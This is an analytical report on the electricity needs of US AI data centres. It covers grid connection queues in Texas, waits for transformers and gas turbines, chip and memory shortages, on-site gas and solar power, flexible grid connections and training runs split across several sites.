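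The difference exists mainly because the national figure includes many companies that run models but don't train large ones. Facebook, now Meta, reported in a 2022 paper that 70 percent of its AI power capacity went to inference, 20 percent to training and 10 percent to experiments. Google's figures from the same year were 60 percent for inference and 40 percent for training. Both sets of figures predate the race to build large language models.

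The split between training and inference affects how much electricity a given amount of capacity uses. On Berkeley Lab's assumptions, a training server uses about twice as much energy in a year as the same server doing inference, so a national shift toward inference holds down the total. But the 20 percent utilisation that Smith and colleagues assume for inference comes from ordinary company data centres, where servers sit idle at night. A developer as short of chips as Anthropic is unlikely to leave four-fifths of its inference capacity unused.

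AI agents could keep the machines even busier because they can work through the night. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), today's data centres use enough electricity to generate more text than the world's adults could read in a year, so the expected growth must come mostly from other uses, such as agents. If agents do run through the night, the 782 TWh case is a better guide to 2030 than the 649 TWh case for any given number of chips.

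## What delays new capacity: chips, equipment or grid connections?

Forecasts of electricity use depend on data centres being built, connected to the grid and filled with chips, and these steps take very different amounts of time. A developer can put up a data centre in about two years and install its chips within months, but a gas turbine ordered today would probably arrive in the early 2030s, and a new high-voltage line can take as long. In 2026, chip supply has limited the industry's total computing capacity, while power equipment and grid connections have had more effect on which sites open and when. These roles could reverse around 2028.

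### One site from decision to operation

Crusoe started building OpenAI's Stargate campus on an 875-acre site in Abilene, Texas, in mid-2024 and planned to reach 1.2 GW two years later. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Oracle, the cloud company that runs the campus for OpenAI, told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had received six of the eight buildings. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Epoch AI puts those six at 618 MW and estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. At the same average size, all eight would total 824 MW. The 1.2 GW may include capacity that Crusoe requested but the machines don't yet use.

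Land rarely delays new data centers, because developers can build far from cities without users noticing the distance. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand words. Developers look for places with spare power and natural gas, few regulatory hurdles and fairly flat ground.

Permits can take longer, especially for sites that generate power. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit in a few hours, so developers keep diesel for emergencies. A state can also stop issuing permits, as Texas did for data centres between September and November 2026.

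Construction can take much less than two years. xAI reportedly built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. It moved into an existing factory and may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. A developer starting on empty land can't save that much time and needs a few thousand workers at once. Those workers compete with residents for housing, and rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50 percent. Labour raises costs and can slow a site, but firms can bring in workers much sooner than manufacturers can deliver large electrical equipment.

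| Stage | Recent lead time |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | Often under a year, unless a state stops issuing permits |
| Grid study in Texas | A little over a year, before the state paused the process |
| New high-voltage line | 4 to 8 years |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years (mid-2025) |
| Gas turbine | Delivery in 2030 to 2032 |
| Building | About 2 years |
| Computing capacity | Ordered 12 to 18 months ahead |
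| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to about three months |

A developer can work on several of these stages at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build a one-gigawatt site in Texas and run it on grid power. The building could be ready in early 2029, along with chips ordered in 2027. But the company can't apply for the next grid study until summer 2027. If that study takes a little over a year, the company will learn in late 2028 which grid upgrades it needs. Transformers ordered then would arrive around mid-2031. If the site also needs a new transmission line, it might not get full power until 2032 or later.

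A company could save two years by ordering transformers before the grid connection study ends, but it might then own expensive equipment for a site that can't connect. Many developers instead apply for connections in several places or build their own power plants.

### How a large user connects to the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Before a data centre can connect, engineers carry out a transmission study to check whether existing lines can carry enough power to the site. If they can't, the utility has to add lines or substations, and the customer pays for much of the work. ERCOT must then approve the site before it can draw power.

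Until 2026, ERCOT's process handled requests to connect data centers and other large loads one at a time. If an area had 500 megawatts of spare capacity and a developer asked for 400, a study would find that the project fit. If a second developer asked for 400 more before that study ended, its result would no longer hold, because the two projects together would need a new line. Jeff Billo, who is in charge of connections at ERCOT, said the repeated studies had created a "doom loop", according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026).

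In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a replacement process in which ERCOT studies all qualifying projects of 75 megawatts or more together, shares out the available capacity and plans the upgrades for the group. ERCOT was the first American grid operator to do this for large users. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) gives the original schedule for the first group, Batch Zero. Applicants were to learn their classification in August 2026, and ERCOT was to publish a transmission plan for the group in autumn 2027.

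The schedule slipped almost immediately. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres seeking connections, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing grid power. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted either pause, although the state had resumed issuing permits. A developer in Texas could therefore get permission to build a large site but not to power it from the grid.

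Waiting times for grid connections vary a lot from place to place. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility Dominion said in 2024 that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that US power plants completed in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating. This figure doesn't measure the wait for data centres, although it often appears in debates about them. Slow power plant connections can still delay data centres, because a utility that lacks spare generation may need a new plant before it can serve them.

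### Why requests exceed real projects

ERCOT's queue of large users seeking grid connections stood at an estimated 474 GW in August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of a little over 90 GW, and four times the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to reach in 2030. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that much of the load would never come.

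| Date | Requests in ERCOT's queue |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 63 GW |
| Early 2026 | 233 GW |
| June 2026 | 438 GW |
| August 2026 | 474 GW |

Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reported that a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, so speculators could claim a place without financing or building approval. Serious developers also inflated the total, because many applied at several sites and planned to build at whichever one worked out best. If a company that needs 1 GW applies at five sites, it adds 5 GW to the queue.

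Early in 2026, more than half of ERCOT's queue, about 128 GW, came from projects that hadn't submitted any studies for ERCOT to review. Only about 7.5 GW had connected, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. A state law, Senate Bill 6, introduced a $100,000 fee and made applicants disclose duplicate requests. BIC Magazine expected the fee to shrink the queue, but requests doubled over the next several months. The commission was still putting the rules into effect, so they hadn't been fully tested. But $100,000 is very little for a company planning a $32 billion campus like Abilene. The law also requires applicants to prove they control their site, which is probably a better filter.

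Requests that never lead to a project still cause delays. ERCOT has to study them, and they can make a real project appear to need a bigger line than it does. They also distort planning. In a preliminary forecast in April 2026, ERCOT projected peak demand of 368 GW in 2032, including more than 250 GW from large users. Its chief executive said the forecast was higher than he expected.

In September, ERCOT sorted the requests according to how far along they were.

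| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Base load", the top tier (conditional) | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| "Studied load", the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

The three groups total 497 GW in 735 projects, while the August queue held 474 GW in more than 1,800 requests, so the two counts don't cover the same list. Projects in the top tier are on average less than half as large as the others, which fits the idea that less developed proposals tend to have less realistic sizes.

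Even the top tier's total may be too high. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies that data centres nationwide will need about 104 GW more grid capacity between 2024 and 2030. The top Texas tier alone equals 64 percent of that, and the first two tiers together exceed it by almost 90 GW. Some of the Texas projects are factories or cryptocurrency mines, and some would open after 2030, but these can't explain the whole difference.

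ERCOT's audit should give a better count. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that 95 percent of the projects had answered ERCOT's survey of more than 250 questions. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six had indicated they would agree. Outsiders will therefore see mainly totals and won't be able to check which projects have land, money and a customer.

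### Lines, transformers and turbines

A real project with a completed study still has to wait for equipment. American electricity demand grew slowly from 2000 to 2023, and utilities had spare capacity from earlier expansions. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that the industry had "got out of practice". He attributes about half of the current growth in demand to data centres and the rest to new factories, electric vehicles and electric heating, so data-centre developers aren't the only customers waiting for upgrades. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

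Transformers are a separate source of delay. Power travels long distances at high voltage, and large transformers at a substation lower the voltage before the power reaches the site. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order. In mid-2025, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid.

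More recent company reports suggest that the shortage will last several years. In October 2026 GE Vernova, one of the main makers of turbines and grid equipment, agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes the insulated terminals and coils that high-voltage transformers need. Trench had about $5 billion of orders and framework agreements, some running into the 2030s, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026). Trench's new plant in North Carolina will start making equipment for 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage used on the American grid, in late 2027. GE Vernova also expects the factories it acquired in its deal with the transformer maker Prolec to increase their output significantly in 2028.

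Siemens Energy, GE Vernova's German competitor, reported in November that it had orders of €164 billion, against yearly sales of €44 billion, according to dpa's *Energietechnik* (2026). The gap shows that demand for this equipment is outpacing production. But a new customer doesn't necessarily have to wait almost four years, because the total also covers wind turbines and long service contracts.

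Gas turbines currently have the longest wait of any equipment a data centre needs. GE Vernova publishes the capacity it has under contract, which includes both firm orders and slot reservations. A slot reservation holds a customer's place on the production schedule before it places a firm order.

| Date | GE Vernova's gas turbine capacity under contract |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
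| June 2026 | 116 GW |
| December 2026 (company forecast) | at least 130 GW |
| December 2027 (company forecast) | at least 150 GW |

The first three figures come from GE Vernova's own results (GE Vernova, 2025, 2026). The forecast for the end of 2026 comes from a German wire report, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026), which adds that customers have booked some production capacity years ahead. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that in July the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By late 2026 it was selling several slots for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), an automatically generated summary of remarks by GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik.

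GE Vernova plans to reach an output of 30 GW a year by 2030. Its 130 GW order book would take more than four years to fill even at that rate, which the company hasn't reached yet, so delivery dates in 2031 and 2032 are consistent with its orders. New machinery takes six to twelve months to reach its planned output, so more investment now would have little effect before 2028. Strazik also said he doesn't see a need for additional capital to meet current demand, though he isn't capping output at 30 GW.

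Like a grid queue, a turbine order book can include projects that never happen. Customers who reserve slots may later decide not to order, which would free those slots for others. But a reservation costs money and requires a contract with the manufacturer, so GE Vernova's orders are probably much less speculative than ERCOT's queue. The company has an interest in telling investors that its backlog is long and secure, but its prices support that description. New contracts cost 10 to 20 percent more than comparable ones did at the end of the previous year.

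One project can take a large part of this supply. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has ordered just under 8 GW of equipment for a single site in Ohio. That would be more than a quarter of GE Vernova's planned output for 2030, and most shipments won't start until 2028 and 2029.

### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI accelerator needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging that joins them, and a shortage of any one holds up the finished chip. TSMC of Taiwan makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and most other designers of AI chips, etching the circuits onto silicon wafers in a factory, or "fab". SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, the fast memory that holds a model's weights. A packaging plant then mounts each processor next to several stacks of HBM.

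Fabs are the slowest part to expand. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but he expected this to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the main benefit coming in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, TSMC can get more from its existing fabs, for example by moving production lines from older chips to newer ones.

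Packaging was the main bottleneck when demand for Nvidia's chips took off in 2023. Suppliers can add packaging lines faster than fabs because packaging is less exacting than etching circuits, and TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity severalfold. But larger processors with more memory stacks each use more of that capacity, so the number of finished chips grows more slowly than capacity does.

Memory became seriously scarce in late 2025. According to Micron, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. As the three manufacturers shifted production to HBM, they made less memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and prices rose for all buyers. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. In December, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM and could meet only half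 to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers. It expected the market to stay tight beyond 2026 and planned to produce the first wafers at a new Idaho fab in mid-2027. A new fab takes time to reach full output, so the shortage seems unlikely to ease before 2028.

Suppliers profit from shortages, so they have some reason to describe them as lasting. Memory makers are also cautious about building too much because they lost heavily when prices collapsed in 2023. But buyers act as if chips are scarce. Google reportedly rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX at a premium, and Anthropic can't meet all the demand for its models.

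The chips that suppliers do sell in 2026 could still need roughly 24 GW of power. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year, and the same growth would bring 2026 sales to 30 million. In Blackwell racks, those would have a computing load of about 20 GW, or 24 GW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.2.

If half to three-quarters of those chips go to the United States, a single year of chip sales would require 12 to 18 GW of new American sites, equal to 15 to 22 campuses the size of Abilene's eight buildings. ERCOT had connected about 7.5 GW of large users in total by early 2026. Newer chips that do more work per watt would lower the estimate, but chip production is already large enough to strain the grid, even though it falls well short of demand.

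### Which limit binds first?

Two executives gave opposite answers. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was a shortage of finished buildings with power, not of chips, and that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. In January 2026 TSMC's Wei said that the cloud companies, his customers' customers, had told him that they had planned for power years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

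Both can be right, because Nadella was describing one company's shortage of ready buildings at one moment, while Wei was describing the industry's orders for the next few years. Each also had a reason to put it that way, since Nadella was explaining why Microsoft couldn't serve more customers and Wei was justifying a very large investment plan.

The published forecasts also measure different things. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that energy will probably not stop compute from scaling before 2030. That finding covers compute wherever developers build it, so it could hold even if many American projects opened years late.

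Wilden (2026) reports in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America's analysts projected data centre demand would exceed planned utility capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. The analysts expected on-site gas plants and batteries to fill part of this gap. The size of the gap is hard to reconcile with BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW of data centre demand in 2030. The two figures are nearly equal, even though BloombergNEF's includes data centres already running. Either Bank of America assumes much higher demand or it counts very little of the planned utility capacity as available to data centres.

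Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in November 2024 that power shortages would restrict operations at 40 percent of existing AI data centres by 2027. The prediction doesn't include how much computing they would lose. Howden, an insurance broker, also says power is the limiting factor. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance firm, told Osmonbekov that she expected 50 to 60 percent of data centre projects to take longer than the one to two years that companies hope for. Abilene, which had its own gas supply, took more than two years, so it would count as delayed by that standard.

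| Source | What it measures | Where and when | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Whether compute can keep scaling | World, to 2030 | None apparent |
| Bank of America | Data centre demand minus planned utility additions | US, through 2030 | Finances and advises energy and technology companies |
| BloombergNEF | Capacity that chip sales imply minus capacity it expects companies to build | US, by 2033 | Sells energy research |
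| Gartner | Share of AI data centres short of power | Existing sites, by 2027 | Sells advice to technology buyers |
| Marsh | Share of projects that open late | US, next one to two years | Insures energy projects |
| TSMC | Shortage of chips among its customers | World, 2026 | Makes the chips |

BloombergNEF compares the chip and energy limits most directly, because it expresses both in gigawatts. It projects that energy would be the tighter limit by 63 GW in 2033, but this depends on chip forecasts seven years ahead, which are highly uncertain.

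Power can also be the tighter limit without stopping growth. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the power available by 2030 could support a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production about 9 × 10²⁹. By that estimate developers would reach the power limit first, but only at about 400 times the compute of Grok 4. The safety report's finding is therefore compatible with forecasts of a US power shortage. The two would conflict only if the shortage were forecast to stop frontier developers from scaling before 2030, and neither Bank of America's gap nor Gartner's share of sites establishes that.

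Chips were probably the main limit on the industry's total computing in 2026, although Microsoft and others were short of powered buildings in particular places. If power were the main limit everywhere, chips would pile up in warehouses and their rental prices would fall. Instead, rental prices rose in 2026, and by late 2025 CoreWeave was installing new chips within weeks.

If suppliers' dates hold, from about 2028 a shortage of power is more likely than a shortage of chips to hold back new American sites. Micron and TSMC expect new fabs to add supply between 2027 and 2029, while GE Vernova is selling turbines for delivery as late as 2032 and transmission lines take at least four years. Frontier developers would be in a better position than most because they can outbid other customers for sites that already have power. They can also build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection,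 though many of those plants need the same turbines that utilities are ordering.

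## How do developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Developers facing a late grid connection can generate power on site, agree to use less power when the grid is short of it, split a training run across several sites, or build abroad. On-site generation has advanced the most, mainly because idle chips cost far more than expensive electricity.

### What a year's delay costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, value an idle chip at what its owner could earn by renting it out, $2.40 an hour for an H100. They allow 131 MW of power capacity for every 100,000 chips. A 1 GW site would therefore hold about 763,000 chips, and a year's delay would cost:

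763,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $16 billion

That assumes customers rent every chip for every hour. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*), or $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt.

The loss is smaller if the developer hasn't bought the chips yet. If the computing equipment costs $25 billion and lasts five years, putting off the purchase for a year avoids about $5 billion of depreciation, so the delay costs $5 billion to $7 billion. A developer whose chips have already arrived can't avoid that depreciation.

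Paying more for electricity costs a developer far less than opening late. A 1 GW site drawing 80 percent of its capacity on average uses about 7 TWh a year, so an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $0.7 billion a year. Even by the lower estimate, opening one year late costs as much as paying that premium for seven years.

### Gas turbines and engines

The largest gas turbines use the least fuel per unit of electricity, but manufacturers are selling them for delivery around 2031. Developers who need power sooner buy smaller machines, such as trailer-mounted turbines derived from jet engines, or piston engines that produce a few megawatts each. These burn more gas for the same output, but developers can install them within weeks of delivery. Crusoe acquired 29 such turbines of 34 MW each, 986 MW in total, for OpenAI's Abilene campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year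 waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*.

xAI has relied on mobile turbines more than any other frontier developer. Its Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the state's regulator signed with an xAI subsidiary on 30 July, gives the size and arrival date of every mobile turbine there.

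| Arrival at Southaven | Turbines | Rated capacity | Deadline to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | August 2026 for 11, end of 2026 for 7 |
| 30 November 2025 to 6 January 2026 | 9 | 170 MW | December 2026 |
| 24 March to 15 July 2026 | 42 | 1,200 MW | March to July 2027 |
| Total | 69 | 1,776 MW | |

xAI thus added 1.2 GW in under four months, while a new grid connection of that size usually takes years. Part of the speed came from a legal exemption. Mississippi treats a turbine that stays on its trailer and leaves within a year as a mobile source of pollution, which doesn't need an air permit. In April 2026 the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, asked a federal court to shut the plant until xAI obtained permits. The Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side in June. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier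 models able to support national-security work, as Gaffney reports, so the government was defending a power plant partly because of the closed model that depends on it.

In the July order, the regulator accepted that xAI hadn't broken Mississippi's permitting rules, and xAI agreed not to bring in more mobile turbines. Environmental groups said the agreement would allow another year of illegal pollution, according to the Memphis Flyer. The lawsuit is based on the federal Clean Air Act, and a court could interpret the exemption more narrowly than the state does.

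A permanent 1.2 GW plant of 41 turbines is supposed to replace the mobile fleet, and xAI received a permit for it in March 2026. Some of these turbines have already been delayed by late deliveries, so the regulator let 13 of the mobile ones run past their first year. The 42 newest mobile turbines, which have the same combined capacity as the permanent plant, must stop between March and July 2027. If xAI's suppliers fall further behind, Colossus 2 will lose power unless the regulator extends the deadlines. Anthropic shares this risk because it rents part of Colossus 2.

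Mobile turbines keep some of their value because the owner can move them to the next site. SpaceX, xAI's parent, agreed on 30 April to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, according to Gizmodo's account of SpaceX's share-sale filing. In July, SpaceX bought APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of trailer-mounted generators.

Anthropic is reportedly buying its own generators too. The Financial Times reported in November that it had paid about $3.4 billion for commitments covering 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company answered its questions (CNA, *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*). The evidence for this deal is weaker than for xAI's purchases, which appear in a regulator's order and a company filing. The generators may also be piston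 engines rather than turbines, since Tom's Hardware says OnePWR had ordered them from Caterpillar, which makes both.

If the reported price is right, Anthropic paid $2,000 per kilowatt, or $2 billion per gigawatt, including the engineering and construction capability to install the generators. That is well below the cost of a year's delay. OnePWR had ordered the generators about two years earlier and needed more financing, so Anthropic was buying a place near the front of Caterpillar's queue. The purchase gets Anthropic power sooner but doesn't add to the world's supply of generators.

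A gas plant that runs without a grid connection also needs a pipeline with spare capacity and enough extra generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, so part of the 1,776 MW at Southaven is probably reserve. xAI has also bought Tesla's Megapack batteries, which Electrek says mostly store power from gas.

### Solar panels and batteries

Newkirk and colleagues, several of whom also work on Berkeley Lab's national forecasts, examined whether solar power could replace both gas and the grid entirely. They modelled a training site with 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations across the continental United States, using local weather to estimate the hourly power needs of the chips and cooling. For each location, they designed the cheapest system of each type that could meet the full load in 99 percent of hours, and compared it with buying power from the grid.

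Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, while the grid and most buildings use alternating current. A conventional solar site converts the power to alternating current and back, losing some of it and paying for the converters. Keeping everything on direct current reduced the lifetime cost of energy by 18 percent on average, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Electricity from solar panels and batteries still usually cost more than grid power. For a direct-current system in West Texas, it cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. Long cloudy spells affect the cost more than average sunshine does, because the batteries have to last through the worst one. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California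 one.

The ranking changed once Newkirk and colleagues added the rental value of the chips that would sit idle during construction. They assumed a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. They also tested a case where the gas plant is built faster.

| Cheapest option once delay is counted | Gas plant takes 4 years | Gas plant takes 3 years |
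|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries on direct current | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |
| Gas turbines | almost none | 35% |

By a rough calculation, a site with 100,000 chips loses $2.1 billion of rental value for each year its opening is delayed. It uses about 0.9 TWh a year, so at the Texas prices above, solar power costs about $190 million a year more than grid power. Over 25 years, discounted at the study's 7 percent rate, that premium comes to a little over $2 billion. Solar is therefore worth the extra cost if it opens the site more than about a year earlier than the grid would. In East Texas, where a grid connection takes three years, the two options are nearly equal, with the grid slightly ahead in the full model. Where the wait is five years, solar is clearly better.

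The result depends on the value of an idle chip. In the median location, solar beats the grid as long as a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. If a developer can delay buying its chips and avoid $5 billion of depreciation on a gigawatt of equipment, the loss per idle chip-hour falls from $2.40 to about $1.65. Solar would then beat the grid in only about half the country.

Several other assumptions favour solar. The gas option uses only permanent turbines, although xAI got more than a gigawatt of mobile ones running in months. Newkirk and colleagues also left out piston engines, fuel cells and nuclear reactors, and assumed that developers can get land without delay. If solar panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a 1 GW site drawing 0.8 GW needs at least 3.2 GW of them. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover more than 13,000 acres, about 15 times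 the area of the Abilene campus. Recharging the batteries after cloudy weather would require even more panels.

Newkirk and colleagues made some assumptions that work against solar. They left out the cost of new lines and substations for a grid connection, and they assumed a gas plant takes four years to build, though a turbine ordered today would take longer than that to arrive. Their waiting times for the grid come from power plants that connected between 2018 and 2023, so they could be too long or too short for data centres. Direct-current equipment for sites this large is new, and some of the safety devices aren't yet on the market.

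The claim that speed matters more than the price of energy is better supported than the claim that solar is the fastest choice. xAI's planned solar farm next to Colossus is 100 MW, compared with 1,776 MW of mobile gas turbines.

### Fuel cells and nuclear power

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It emits much less of the smog-forming pollution that delays air permits, and it produces direct current. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, said in 2025 that it had delivered a system for an Oracle data centre in 55 days. But Bloom planned to be able to make only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, while chip sales that year could require 12 to 18 GW of new American sites. Fuel cells also need a gas supply, and operators have to replace the cells every few years.

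Nuclear power will come later. The quickest route is to reopen a closed reactor, but the country has only a few in good enough condition. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of output from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, plans to restart in 2027 for about $1.6 billion. That is about $1,900 per kilowatt, close to the reported price of Anthropic's generators. The power will travel over the grid, so the deal adds to the supply of electricity without removing the need for a connection. Google's first small new reactor from the developer Kairos Power is due in 2030 and could easily be late because it is the first of its kind.

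### Cutting back for a few hours

Utilities size the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its draw during peak hours could connect without new power plants. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the grid could take this way. They added a constant new load to nine years of hourly demand data from 22 regions, which cover about 95 percent of the country's peak demand, and calculated how often the total would exceed each region's past peaks.

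The last column prices the lost computing for a 1 GW site, at $16 billion for a full year.

| Energy the new users give up in a year | New demand the grid could take | Average length of a cut | Lost computing per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours | $40 million |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours | $80 million |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours | $160 million |

Data centres would rarely have to shut down completely, because at least half of the new load could keep running in most of the hours when power is cut. Even at 1 percent, the cuts would cost a site about a hundredth as much as a year's delay. Berkeley Lab's reference case has data centres' average draw growing by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, so in theory the grid could meet all of that growth through flexible connections.

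In practice, grids would absorb less than the Duke estimate, which compares total supply and demand in each region and ignores the lines between them. Even a flexible site has to wait if it needs a new substation or transmission line. New factories and electric vehicles would also use some of the spare capacity.

Field tests have been small. In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand, while keeping performance within agreed limits. A cluster that size draws a few hundred kilowatts, and a gigawatt campus draws thousands of times more. Google reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in Nebraska in 2024, and in August 2025 it signed agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to do so regularly.

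The type of work affects how easily a site can cut its power use. A developer can delay experiments and synthetic data generation without outsiders noticing, but customers expect immediate answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so slowing some of them slows the rest. A site with a few hours of battery storage, or its own generators, can stop drawing from the grid and keep its chips running. The cost of the batteries is easy to justify if the utility offers to connect the site sooner in return.

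### One training run on several sites

A developer that can't get a gigawatt in one place may be able to get 200 MW in each of five places. Google has trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Microsoft is trying much longer distances. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its new Atlanta data centre would work with one in Wisconsin, nearly 700 miles away, as a "massive supercomputer".

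The sites have to exchange results as they train. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then average their changes and continue from the same updated weights. Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, write the time for one transfer as:

transfer time = 2 × distance ÷ signal speed + size of the update ÷ bandwidth

Distance matters very little for a large model because a signal in fibre takes only about 11 milliseconds to go from Atlanta to Wisconsin and back. But an update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 trillion bits. Suppose the chips compute for 20 seconds in each step.

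| Link between sites | Sites exchange updates | Transfer time | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | every step | 160 seconds | 89% |
| 10 terabits a second | every step | 1.6 seconds | 7% |
| 100 gigabits a second | every 100 steps | 160 seconds | 7% |

A developer can therefore either pay for a link a hundred times faster or exchange updates a hundred times less often. Exchanging less often lets the copies drift further apart, so the model may need more training to reach the same quality.

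Epoch AI explored the first option in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), which sketched a 10 GW training run spread over about two dozen American sites joined by thousands of kilometres of fibre. It judged the plan technically feasible. Each site would need around 400 MW, which is far easier to find than 10 GW in one place. Even at $1 million a mile, 3,000 miles of new fibre would cost $3 billion, compared with about $270 billion for 10 GW of data centres at Abilene's price. The harder part is managing two dozen construction projects that each need their own permits and power supply and must all be ready at the same time.

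Mehboob and Zink studied the energy wasted in the second option while sites wait for one another. Idle chips still use a good deal of power, and if every site reports to one central point, all of them wait for the slowest. Their system, PowerScale, groups nearby sites into clusters. Sites within a cluster exchange updates often and wait for one another, while the clusters send combined updates to the centre less often and without waiting. PowerScale also regroups sites when their available power changes.

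A test of PowerScale emulated 100 sites, each with between 10 and 100 percent of its full power. To reach the same accuracy, PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than the standard single-centre method. It used 2.4 times less than the best earlier system and took about as long. Much of the gain came from letting the clusters report without waiting, which cut both time and energy by about a third compared with making every cluster wait.

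The result is weak evidence about frontier training because Mehboob and Zink simulated the network and trained small models, mainly an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The saving also varied a lot with the task. On a text-prediction model, it was 1.65-fold over the standard method and only 1.15-fold over the best earlier system. Mehboob and Zink compared ways of splitting a run only with one another, so the 3.9-fold saving doesn't mean that a split run uses less energy than one at a single site. A split run would normally use more, since it adds communication and waiting to the same amount of computing.

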